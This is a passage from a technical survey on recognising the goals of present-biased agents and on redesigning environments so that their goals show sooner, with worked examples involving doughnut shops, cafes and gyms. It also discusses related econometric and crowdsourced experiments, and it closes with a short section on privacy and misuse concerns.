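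The mistakes carried over to real delays, since how someone valued shrinking payments predicted how they valued delayed ones, with a correlation of 0.34. In a separate experiment with 645 people, those who were confident in their choices discounted almost exponentially, and the hyperbolic pattern came mostly from people who doubted their choices. Describing the payments or delays with complicated arithmetic made the pattern stronger.

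This weakens one common argument for assuming hyperbolic discounting. Moore and colleagues, for instance, would use a questionnaire to estimate a person's discount rate, k. A high k estimated from questions about money may partly reflect trouble applying percentages repeatedly, which is little help in predicting whether the person will walk past a doughnut shop.

However, the findings don't show that people lack present bias. Enke and colleagues study choices about money and leave open whether those choices measure time preferences. They also find that one kind of test avoids the problem because it compares the same choice with and without an added delay.

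### Adding the same delay to both rewards

At the junction, the naive agent with k = 1 slightly prefers the doughnut (5 against 4.8). Suppose both places now have a queue that takes one step. The doughnut is then worth 10/3 ≈ 3.33 and the cafe 24/6 = 4, so the agent goes to the cafe.

An exponential discounter would keep its preference for any value of γ, so the test doesn't require knowing how impatient the agent is or how much it likes doughnuts.

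Most of the rival explanations also predict no reversal. An agent that believes D1 is closed still wants a doughnut. An agent whose foresight has shrunk to three steps still sees the doughnut, now two steps away, and still doesn't see the cafe. But the queue could change how far ahead the agent looks, which would make this result less clear.

Slips increase the number of walks the test needs. Under softmax choice with α = 10, the naive agent picks the doughnut 88% of the time without the queue and almost never with it, so a few walks are enough. With α = 1, it picks the doughnut 55% of the time without the queue and 34% with it. An exponential agent's choices would also become less consistent with the queue, because the values move closer together, but it would still pick the same option more often. The observer would therefore need to establish that the agent picks the doughnut more than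 half the time without the queue, which takes around 400 walks.

The test doesn't rule out random patience. If the gym member who is patient on a quarter of days has to decide a step in advance whether to exercise, they don't yet know how patient they will be, so they use the average factor, 0.625. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30 · 0.625 = 2.75, and they choose to exercise. If they decide at the gym, they go home three times out of four, so their behavior looks just like present bias.

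With fewer patient days, the reversal goes the other way. If only one day in twenty is patient, the average discount factor is 0.525 and exercising is worth −0.25, so the agent plans not to exercise but then does so on a patient day. Present bias alone doesn't produce reversals towards patience in this example, so observing them would be evidence that the agent's patience varies randomly.

### Offering to close the doughnut shop

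The sophisticated agent takes the long road, worth 2.67, only to avoid D2. If D2 were closed, it could take the route to the cafe through the junction, worth 3. It would therefore give up as much as 0.33 of present value to have D2 closed. An exponential agent that makes no mistakes gains nothing from the closure, because it will follow its plan even if D2 is open.

The naive agent wouldn't pay anything either, because it already expects to walk past D2. A refusal is therefore no evidence against naive present bias. It doesn't rule out a sophisticated present-biased agent either, since closing D2 helps that agent only if the cafe is worth between 20 and 25.

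Agents with random patience value a commitment contract differently from present-biased agents. For the gym member with one patient day in four, joining is worth 0.75 if they can decide on the day whether to exercise. A contract that forces them to exercise reduces this to −1 + ½ · 2.75 = 0.375, so they would pay to avoid it. A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 wouldn't join without the contract. With the contract, joining is worth −1 + ½ · 14 = 6, so this agent would pay up to 6 for it.

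| Explanation | Can the same delay on both rewards reverse the choice? | Response to an offer to remove the tempting option |
|---|---|---|
| Naive present bias | Yes | Pays nothing |
| Sophisticated present bias | Yes | Pays, if it expects to give in |
| Exponential discounting with slips | No | Pays little or nothing |
| False belief about another shop | No | Wants the option kept |
| Foresight that shrinks near temptation | Usually not | Pays only if it foresees the change |
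| Random patience, correctly predicted | Yes, in either direction | Wants the option kept |

Accepting an offer isn't proof of present bias. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, and knows that it takes a wrong turn at the junction 5% of the time, would also give up a little to close D2. The closure is worth about 2% of the trip to this agent, compared with 11% for the sophisticated one. Enke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that noise or confusion can make people appear to want commitment. The observer can check for this by sometimes offering to close the cafe instead. Someone who accepts both offers probably hasn't understood them.

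Some present-biased agents don't want a deadline when offered one as a commitment. In the setting that Heidhues and Strack study, where the net benefit of a task varies at random from day to day, even a sophisticated agent never wants an earlier deadline. A later deadline gives it more chances of a convenient day, and this outweighs the benefit of restraining its later selves.

To detect naivety, the observer needs to know what the agent expects itself to do. Heidhues and Strack point out that bets on the agent's own behaviour can reveal this. Suppose a ticket pays 0.5 if the agent reaches the cafe through the junction. At the start, the naive agent values the ticket at 0.5/8 ≈ 0.06 and buys it at any lower price, but never collects. The sophisticated agent doesn't buy. An agent that only makes occasional mistakes buys and usually collects. The payout has to be small, because a payout above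 1 would raise the value of the cafe above 25 and make the naive agent walk past the doughnut shop.

### Comparing situations that differ only in the future

Economists usually work with records of choices people have already made, so they can't change the delays or make offers. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that, without further assumptions, such records provide no information about how a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent discounts. For any β and δ, some set of rewards reproduces every choice probability exactly, even if the analyst fixes the reward of one action at zero in every state.

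The paper's solution is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some action brings the same immediate reward in two situations where its later consequences differ. Any difference in how often the agent chooses the action must then come from how much the agent cares about the future.

Suppose a gym charges the same price every week, but in some weeks new members get a gift one week after joining. The gift is worth 2, the agent makes softmax choices with α = 1, and its log odds of joining rise by 1.2 in those weeks. The agent must then weight a reward one week away by 1.2/2 = 0.6. This figure alone doesn't show whether the agent discounts hyperbolically, because an exponential agent with γ = 0.6 per week would give the same result.

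A second comparison, with a gift that arrives after two weeks, can separate the possibilities:

| Discounting | Weight at one week | Weight at two weeks | Rise in log-odds for the later gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.63, δ = 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.14 |

The paper proves a similar result for more complicated settings. In general, two exclusion restrictions leave a limited number of possible pairs of β and δ, as long as the equations they produce aren't redundant. If the choices span only two periods, the analyst can learn the product βδ but not β and δ separately. The method doesn't easily extend to naive agents.

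Its main application is to margarine purchases. The pleasure of buying one brand today shouldn't depend on the prices of its rivals. But those prices help predict future prices, and today's purchase may make the shopper loyal to a brand, so a shopper who thinks ahead will take the rivals' prices into account. Four brands and thirty combinations of prices give 3,400 usable comparisons.

An earlier exponential analysis of the same purchases found a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a reward four weeks away would be worth less than 3% of its immediate value. Present bias could explain such a low figure, because an exponential model uses one discount factor for both short-run and long-run impatience. In the paper's simulation, fitting an exponential model to agents with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 gives a discount factor of 0.40, the product of the two. But the estimate could also be low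 because shoppers pay little attention to future margarine prices.

The gift example separates β and δ easily because each gift arrives at a single known time. Most real choices change both the rewards one step away and those two steps away, so β and δ have almost the same effect on the equations. This makes the paper's separate estimates of them very imprecise. The paper therefore recommends looking directly for preference reversals or for a willingness to restrict one's later choices. The queue and the offer to close D2 test for these behaviors.

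### What the timing of a task reveals

Task completion times are easy to observe but, as described earlier, don't identify present bias on their own. Heidhues and Strack also show that a reasonable guess about how the task's net benefit varies can be very misleading.

In their example, an agent without present bias has five periods to complete a task. The net benefit is uniformly distributed, so every value within a certain range is equally likely. The analyst knows the exact probability of completion in each period, the mean and variance of the benefit, and that δ is 1. The analyst is wrong only about the shape of the distribution.

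| Assumed distribution | Estimated β, assuming a naive agent | Estimated β, assuming a sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The logistic row is the most relevant to goal recognition, because modeling the choice between acting and waiting with a softmax amounts to assuming logistic noise. An observer who made that assumption here would find substantial present bias in an agent that has none. The observer couldn't rely on poor fit to detect the mistake, since the wrong distributions can match the completion probabilities very closely. In a related example, where the agent is naive with β = 0.9, the estimates move further from the truth as the number of periods grows.

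Knowing how much the agent would pay to keep the task open helps distinguish present bias from other reasons for delay. For tax filing, the analyst could ask how much someone would pay to have another person file their return immediately. If someone is waiting for a quieter day, the value of waiting should fall quickly as fewer days remain before the deadline. A present-biased person may simply want to put off the effort, in which case the value of waiting falls more slowly.

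For a sophisticated agent whose utility is linear in money, Heidhues and Strack work out exactly which values of β and δ fit such data. In the uniform example with five periods, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits, even if the analyst knows that δ is 1. With twenty periods, the analyst can determine β closely if δ is known, but if it isn't, a β of 0.84 still fits the behaviour of an agent with no present bias.

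## Changing the environment so that the goal shows sooner

An observer who can close a shop to test one explanation can also change the map in advance so that every agent reveals its goal earlier. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced this problem as goal recognition design. The designer looks for changes that lower the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd). This requires predicting how agents will respond to the changed map, so a wrong model of discounting leads to the wrong changes as well as the wrong inferences.

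### Removing actions

The 2014 method changes a map only by removing actions, as a barrier does. The removals must not lengthen the shortest route to any goal, so that people who use the space are not inconvenienced. Within that constraint, the method looks for the lowest possible wcd and then for the fewest removals that achieve it, with no fixed limit on their number. On the five-by-five grid, a long fence and the single barrier above the start would both reduce the wcd to 0, so the method picks the single barrier.

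To calculate the wcd for two goals, Keren and colleagues have a planning program move two imaginary agents at once from the same starting place, one heading for each goal. Each step the agents take together counts as slightly less than two separate steps. The joint plan with the lowest total therefore keeps them together for as long as possible, and the number of steps they share is the wcd. The discount must be small enough that a detour is never worthwhile. On the grid, where each goal is six steps away, a discount below 1/6 per shared step is small enough. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

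When searching for actions to remove, the program only tries those on the two routes that currently share the longest opening. Removing an action can eliminate shortest routes but can't create new ones, as long as the distance to each goal stays the same. Removing an action that is on neither of the two routes therefore leaves both available, and the wcd doesn't change.

With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the shortcut let the program finish 95% of the grid navigation problems, compared with 9% for an exhaustive search. The program lowered the wcd in 21% of them, by an average of about 3.5 actions. In the other three domains, it lowered the wcd in 9% to 47% of problems. Many environments therefore can't be improved this way, at least under the rule that no route may get longer.

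### Agents that stray a little

These results assume agents that always take a shortest route. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) gives each agent an allowance for straying from the shortest route. The designer then considers every route within the allowance. A larger allowance can only add routes, so it never lowers the wcd.

Even a small allowance for extra steps can make a design ineffective. With a barrier above the start and two spare steps, an agent heading for the right-hand goal can go round the barrier on the left, walk up to the top row and step back to the middle. After these six steps, it can still reach either goal within its allowance. The wcd for such agents is therefore still 6, as it was without the barrier. In their 2019 paper, Keren and colleagues show that three barriers reduce it to 0.

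*Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) limits the number of mistakes instead of their cost. It considers every policy with at most u suboptimal actions, in environments where an action's outcome may depend on chance. An agent whose policy includes a suboptimal action in some state always takes that action there, so its mistakes aren't random. The method has to evaluate each policy separately, because combining two could produce an endless loop that no single policy contains, which would make the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) infinite.

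Neither approach describes a present-biased agent well, because both require that an agent seeking a goal eventually reaches it. A naive agent that sets out for the cafe and ends up at D2 therefore doesn't count as seeking the cafe, however large the allowance.

These models can also allow for too much. The corridor example shows how this affects the design. The corridor has a goal at each end and a side reward, the star, just to the left of the start.

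| Model of the agent | wcd | Smallest change that brings it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0 | None needed |
| Hyperbolic, k = 8 | 1 | Remove the star, or add one one-way gate |
| Any route up to two steps longer than the shortest | 2 | Add two one-way gates |

The hyperbolic agent makes one detour, to the star and back, when it seeks A. A one-way gate between the start and the star would prevent it, because the agent couldn't come back. An allowance of two steps covers this detour, but it also covers a pointless step to the right and back by an agent seeking B. The designer therefore needs a second gate on the other side. Removing the star doesn't help in this model, because the allowance depends only on the number of steps, not on the reason for the detour.

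### Redesigning for a hyperbolic agent

A designer who assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 would leave the corridor unchanged. But if the agents discount hyperbolically with k = 8, removing the star would make their goal clear from their first move.

The benefit is smaller if agents sometimes make mistakes. Under softmax choice with α = 10 and equal prior odds, an observer who guesses the goal from the first move is right 66% of the time with the star in place and 73% of the time without it.

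A designer who doesn't want to remove anything could add a second star just to the right of the start. An agent seeking A collects a star on its way, so it has no reason to turn left, and the wcd falls to 0 as before. With α = 10, however, the observer guesses correctly only 64% of the time, slightly less than in the original corridor, because the star on the wrong side still reduces what the agent loses by a wrong first step. A change can therefore lower the wcd for agents that never slip while making goals harder to recognise for agents that do.

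The wcd also doesn't measure how common the worst case is. *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems* (2017) addresses this by introducing expected-case distinctiveness, which weights each goal by how likely it is to be the true one.

Removing side rewards doesn't always help. On the map with the one-way lane, the side reward makes the hyperbolic agent's first move informative, so removing it raises the wcd from 0 to 3. A designer who assumes γ = 0.9 calculates a wcd of 3 for this map and spends money on a problem that these agents don't have.

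Present bias also invalidates the shortcut that made the 2014 search fast. Suppose two sophisticated agents with k = 1 are on the cafe map, and one values the cafe at 21 while the other values it at 8. Both walk straight to D1, the first because it expects to give in at the junction, so the observer can't tell them apart.

If the designer closes D2, the first agent can trust itself to go on to the cafe when it reaches the junction. The cafe is then worth 21/8 = 2.63 from the start, more than the 2.5 it gets from D1, so it sets off towards the junction. The second agent still goes to D1. Closing D2 therefore lowers the wcd from 3 to 0, even though neither agent would have visited D2. A designer using the shortcut would never have tried this change, because the shortcut is limited to actions that the agents take.

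With naive agents, removing an action can raise the wcd even if no route gets longer. Suppose a noodle bar stands next to the cafe, so that the routes to the two share their first six steps. One naive agent wants noodles, which are worth 30 to it, and another wants the cafe, which is worth 24 to it. Both also like doughnuts. If D2 is open, the first agent walks past it and the second goes in, so their paths separate after three steps. Closing D2 keeps them on the same path for all six.

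A designer who expects present bias therefore can't assume that removing actions is safe, or that only actions on the agents' current routes matter. The designer has to recompute what each agent would do on every map under consideration. Even on a six-by-six grid with a start, two goals and no blocked squares, there are 237,336 ways to block five squares.

### Predicting the wcd with a neural network

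Kasumba and colleagues reduce this computation by training a neural network to estimate the wcd. The published version, *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 version.

The method can use any agent model that takes a map and returns a policy, such as a hyperbolic discounter or a network trained on human choices. The policy may depend on time as well as position.

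For a given agent model, the method has two stages. In the first, a program generates random maps and simulates the agent on each one to find the map's wcd. Kasumba and colleagues use 150,000 maps to train a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, to predict the wcd from the layout. For optimal agents on 13-by-13 grids, the mean squared error was about 0.18, so predictions were typically off by about 0.4 of a step.

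The second stage searches for a better map. Let w be the original map, w′ the changed map and h the agent model. For each type of change i, such as blocking or unblocking squares, cᵢ(w, w′) is the cost and Bᵢ the budget. The designer wants the lowest wcd that keeps every cost within its budget. Kasumba and colleagues replace these hard limits with penalties and minimise

L = wcd(w′, h) + Σᵢ λᵢ · (cᵢ(w, w′) − Bᵢ).

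Each λᵢ sets the penalty for an additional change. A larger λᵢ leads to fewer changes, as a smaller budget would. The designer tries several values of λᵢ and records how many changes each one produces, rather than setting the budget directly.

The network is differentiable, so the program can calculate how L would respond to a slight change in each square. Nobody can block a square slightly, so the program turns this into whole changes:

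1. It calculates the gradient, which has one number for each possible change.
2. It makes the change with the highest value. If that change isn't possible, for instance because the square is already blocked, it moves on to the next highest.
3. It calculates the gradient again for the new map and repeats the process until it converges.

This method takes one gradient calculation per step, whereas a greedy search must evaluate every possible single change before making one. But the method is not guaranteed to find the best design. The network may also be less accurate on the heavily altered maps that the method produces than on the random maps it was trained on.

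With optimal agents on six-by-six grids, the new method lowered the wcd about as much as an exhaustive search did. For the largest budget of 19 changes, the new method took 0.2 seconds and the exhaustive search took about 2 seconds. On 13-by-13 grids, neither the exhaustive search nor the 2014 method finished any map within an hour. The new method lowered the wcd more than the greedy searches did, and it was about three times as fast as they were for large budgets.

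The objective has no term for the length of the agents' routes. The 2014 method would reject a barrier that forced people to walk further, but this one would accept it if the barrier lowered the wcd and fitted the budget. A designer who cares about convenience would have to add a constraint on route length.

### The test with hyperbolic agents

Kasumba and colleagues test the method on simulated hyperbolic agents with k = 8, on six-by-six grids. They place small side rewards at random on open squares and make each goal worth ten times the largest side reward. The agents start in the first column, and the goals are in the last two columns.

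These settings create strong temptations. Suppose the only side reward is of the largest size and next to the start, and collecting it adds two steps to the route. A hyperbolic agent with k = 8 makes this detour if its goal is at least four steps away, which is always the case on these grids. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 makes it only if the goal is at least eight steps away. So the two kinds of agent should often behave differently in this test, unlike on a grid where the only reward is at the goal.

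The method reportedly adapts well to these agents. It was several orders of magnitude faster than a greedy search that calculated the true worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), and at least three times as fast as a greedy search that used the network's predictions. The older methods were too slow or didn't apply.

The test shows that a designer can optimise for a known hyperbolic agent, but it compares only search methods, so it doesn't measure how much the designer loses by assuming the wrong kind of agent. Measuring that would require designing maps for optimal agents and then recording how long hyperbolic agents' goals stay hidden on them. Kasumba and colleagues also don't specify whether their hyperbolic agent is naive or sophisticated, although closing one shop can affect these two types very differently. The designer is also given k, so the test doesn't cover inferring it.

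Even so, none of the other goal recognition design methods described here has been tested on a hyperbolic agent at all.

### Tests with people

Kasumba and colleagues also tested their method on people, using a learned model of behaviour instead of a hyperbolic one. The model is the neural network mentioned earlier, which learned from about 70,000 decisions by 160 of the 200 workers they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It predicted 84% of new people's moves in navigation games, compared with 71% for the shortest-path assumption. It predicted 92% of moves by the workers it had learned from, so part of what it learned didn't carry over to new people.

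In the second experiment, they generated 30 maps and prepared four versions of each, with up to 20 changes allowed:

- the original map, with no changes;
- a map from a greedy search that used the learned model;
- a map from their method, assuming shortest paths;
- a map from their method, using the learned model.

Kasumba and colleagues again report 200 workers, who each saw all 30 maps in one of the four versions. An appendix gives 200 as the total, so the same people may have taken part in both experiments. In each game, a worker had to reach one of the two goals, chosen at random. They then paired workers who had different goals on the same map and counted how many actions each pair shared before their goals could be told apart.

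The maps designed with the learned model led to the least overlap. In the quarter of pairs with the least overlap, workers shared no actions on either version of the new method's maps. A program that inferred goals from the first part of each path was also most accurate on the maps designed with the learned model.

The second result partly reflects the setup of the comparison. The program that inferred the goals used the same learned model as the designer, which may have favoured maps made with that model. The count of shared actions doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion. The limit on changes was also generous, since 20 changes are enough to rebuild more than half of a 36-square grid.

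The experiment supports the general claim that a better model of behaviour leads to better designs. It provides little evidence about present bias, because participants only had to reach the goal they were given, and the other goal looked like a blocked square. Nothing on the way could tempt them elsewhere. A test of present bias would need something like the doughnut shop, with rewards that people actually receive at different times.

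### When the change alters where the agent ends up

Removing the star from the corridor changes the agent's route but not its destination. Closing D2 on the cafe map changes both, so a naive agent with k = 1 that values the cafe at 24 now reaches the cafe instead of ending up at D2.

One could object that this isn't recognition, because the designer has changed where the agent ends up instead of discovering where it was going to end up. If D2 reopens, the agent will turn in there again, and an observer who has only watched it on the altered map won't know that.

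How serious this is depends on what the observer wants to know. Closing D2 doesn't change the agent's initial plan, which is to go to the cafe. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would forecast that the agent ends up at the cafe, which is wrong when D2 is open but right when it is closed. However, closing D2 doesn't reveal the agent's initial goal any sooner, because an agent that values the cafe at 24 heads for the junction and one that values it at 8 heads for D1, whether or not D2 is open.

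Closing D2 also removes evidence about how much the agent likes the cafe. A naive agent now goes to the cafe whenever it is worth more than 20, so the observer can no longer tell whether the cafe's value is above or below 25. In the earlier example with thirteen possible values, the information from one walk falls from 1.46 bits to 1.00.

Closing D2 also hides the agent's bias. A naive agent and an exponential one that both value the cafe at 24 take different routes from the junction while D2 is open, but the same route once it is closed. An observer who wants to measure present bias should therefore leave the temptation in place. Dubey and colleagues infer how far ahead an agent plans and how much it remembers, and they look for environments that are informative about such traits. They don't infer present bias, but the cafe map suggests that the same approach could work for it.

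A designer could avoid the objection by requiring every modelled agent to end up where it would have without the change. This rule would allow removing the star but not closing D2. It would be stricter than the 2014 rule about route lengths, which permits the closure because no route to the cafe gets longer. To apply the stricter rule, the designer would need a good model of the agents, since an exponential model predicts that nobody who wants the cafe ever goes to D2.

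Someone who wants to help the agent may prefer to break this rule. The naive agent itself would welcome the closure at the start but object to it at the junction. Without discounting, the closure leaves the agent 14 better off. This figure assumes the designer already knows the agent's rewards, which behaviour alone may not reveal.

### Steering a biased agent

*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022) studies changing the environment solely to influence the agent's behaviour. A principal, such as a website or an assistant program, can't act directly but receives a reward that depends on what the agent does. It changes the environment, within a budget, so that the agent acts as the principal would like.

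Their agent can have any discount function d(t), including a hyperbolic one. They also model a short-sighted agent, which ignores anything more than a fixed number of steps away. As in Evans and colleagues' model of the naive agent, the agent can end up acting differently from how it expected to.

The principal can change the agent's rewards in advance, at a cost equal to the size of the change, and the agent then plans with the new rewards. Or it can offer an unanticipated extra reward at the moment of choice, which Yu and Ho call a nudge.

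On the cafe map, a principal who wants the naive agent to reach the cafe only has to change the agent's choice at the junction, where it values the doughnut at 5 and the cafe at 4.8.

| Change | Smallest size that works |
|---|---|
| Pay the agent as it takes the first step from the junction to the cafe | Just over 0.2 |
| Make the doughnut at D2 worse | Just over 0.4 |
| Make the meal at the cafe better | Just over 1 |

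The payment at the junction is the cheapest because the agent receives it immediately and counts it in full. A better meal is four steps away, so the agent counts only a fifth of the improvement.

For a sophisticated agent, it matters when the principal announces the payment. If the principal announces it in advance, the agent knows that it will resist the doughnut, so it takes the junction road instead of the long one. If the payment is a surprise, the agent has already taken the long road to avoid the junction and never receives the offer.

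Yu and Ho prove that a principal who treats a short-sighted agent as a standard one may get an arbitrarily small share of the reward that the right model would have brought. They state this result for short-sighted agents, but the cafe map shows the same can happen with present bias. Suppose the principal receives 1 if the agent reaches the cafe and nothing otherwise. A principal who assumes γ = 0.9 expects the agent to walk past D2 anyway, so the principal doesn't pay for any change and receives nothing. With the right model, the principal would have paid just over 0.2 and received 1.

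Finding the best changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Yu and Ho therefore replace the agent's strict choice of the best action with a softmax choice. Small changes in the rewards then produce small changes in behaviour, so the principal can use gradients to improve the design step by step. In an experiment with 300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, the changes that Yu and Ho's algorithms chose influenced the workers' decisions and improved the total payoff. This is evidence that such designs work on people, but not that the workers were hyperbolic discounters.

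Other researchers have looked for ways to keep present-biased agents from quitting, such as Kleinberg and Oren's course deadline and Belova and colleagues' guided tasks. In both cases, the designer already knows the agent's goal and wants the agent to finish. One could combine this approach with goal recognition by rewarding the principal for learning the goal early, but neither Yu and Ho nor Kasumba and colleagues test this.

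### Privacy and misuse

Helping an agent and exploiting it require much the same knowledge. Kasumba and colleagues warn that more accurate models of people raise concerns about privacy and could contribute to unethical surveillance, though they say their work doesn't directly facilitate such misuse.

The concern applies to the whole field, because most goal recognition design assumes that agents don't react to being watched. In Keren and colleagues' airport example, a barrier makes all passengers reveal early which gate they are heading for, including the vast majority who are of no interest to security staff. The passengers may not know why the barrier is there, and they have little reason to ask because it doesn't lengthen their walk. Keren and colleagues also suggest rearranging the furniture in a smart home so that the system detects sooner when a resident with a disability is approaching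 a hot oven. This resident benefits from the early recognition and could agree to it beforehand.

A model of present bias creates another risk, because it predicts where people will give in to temptation. Someone who wants to sell doughnuts to naive agents on their way to the cafe could use it to choose a location. With k = 1 and the cafe worth 24, a shop one step off the road attracts them only if the cafe is at least four steps further on.

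People who know they are being observed may try to hide their goals. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* includes a version in which an agent heading for a sensitive location uses its spare steps to follow a route to somewhere else for as long as it can. *Game-Theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (2017) models a game in which a defender blocks a set number of paths at the start and an attacker takes into account that the defender is watching. A present-biased attacker might plan a deceptive detour and then abandon it when close to the target, but neither model allows for this.
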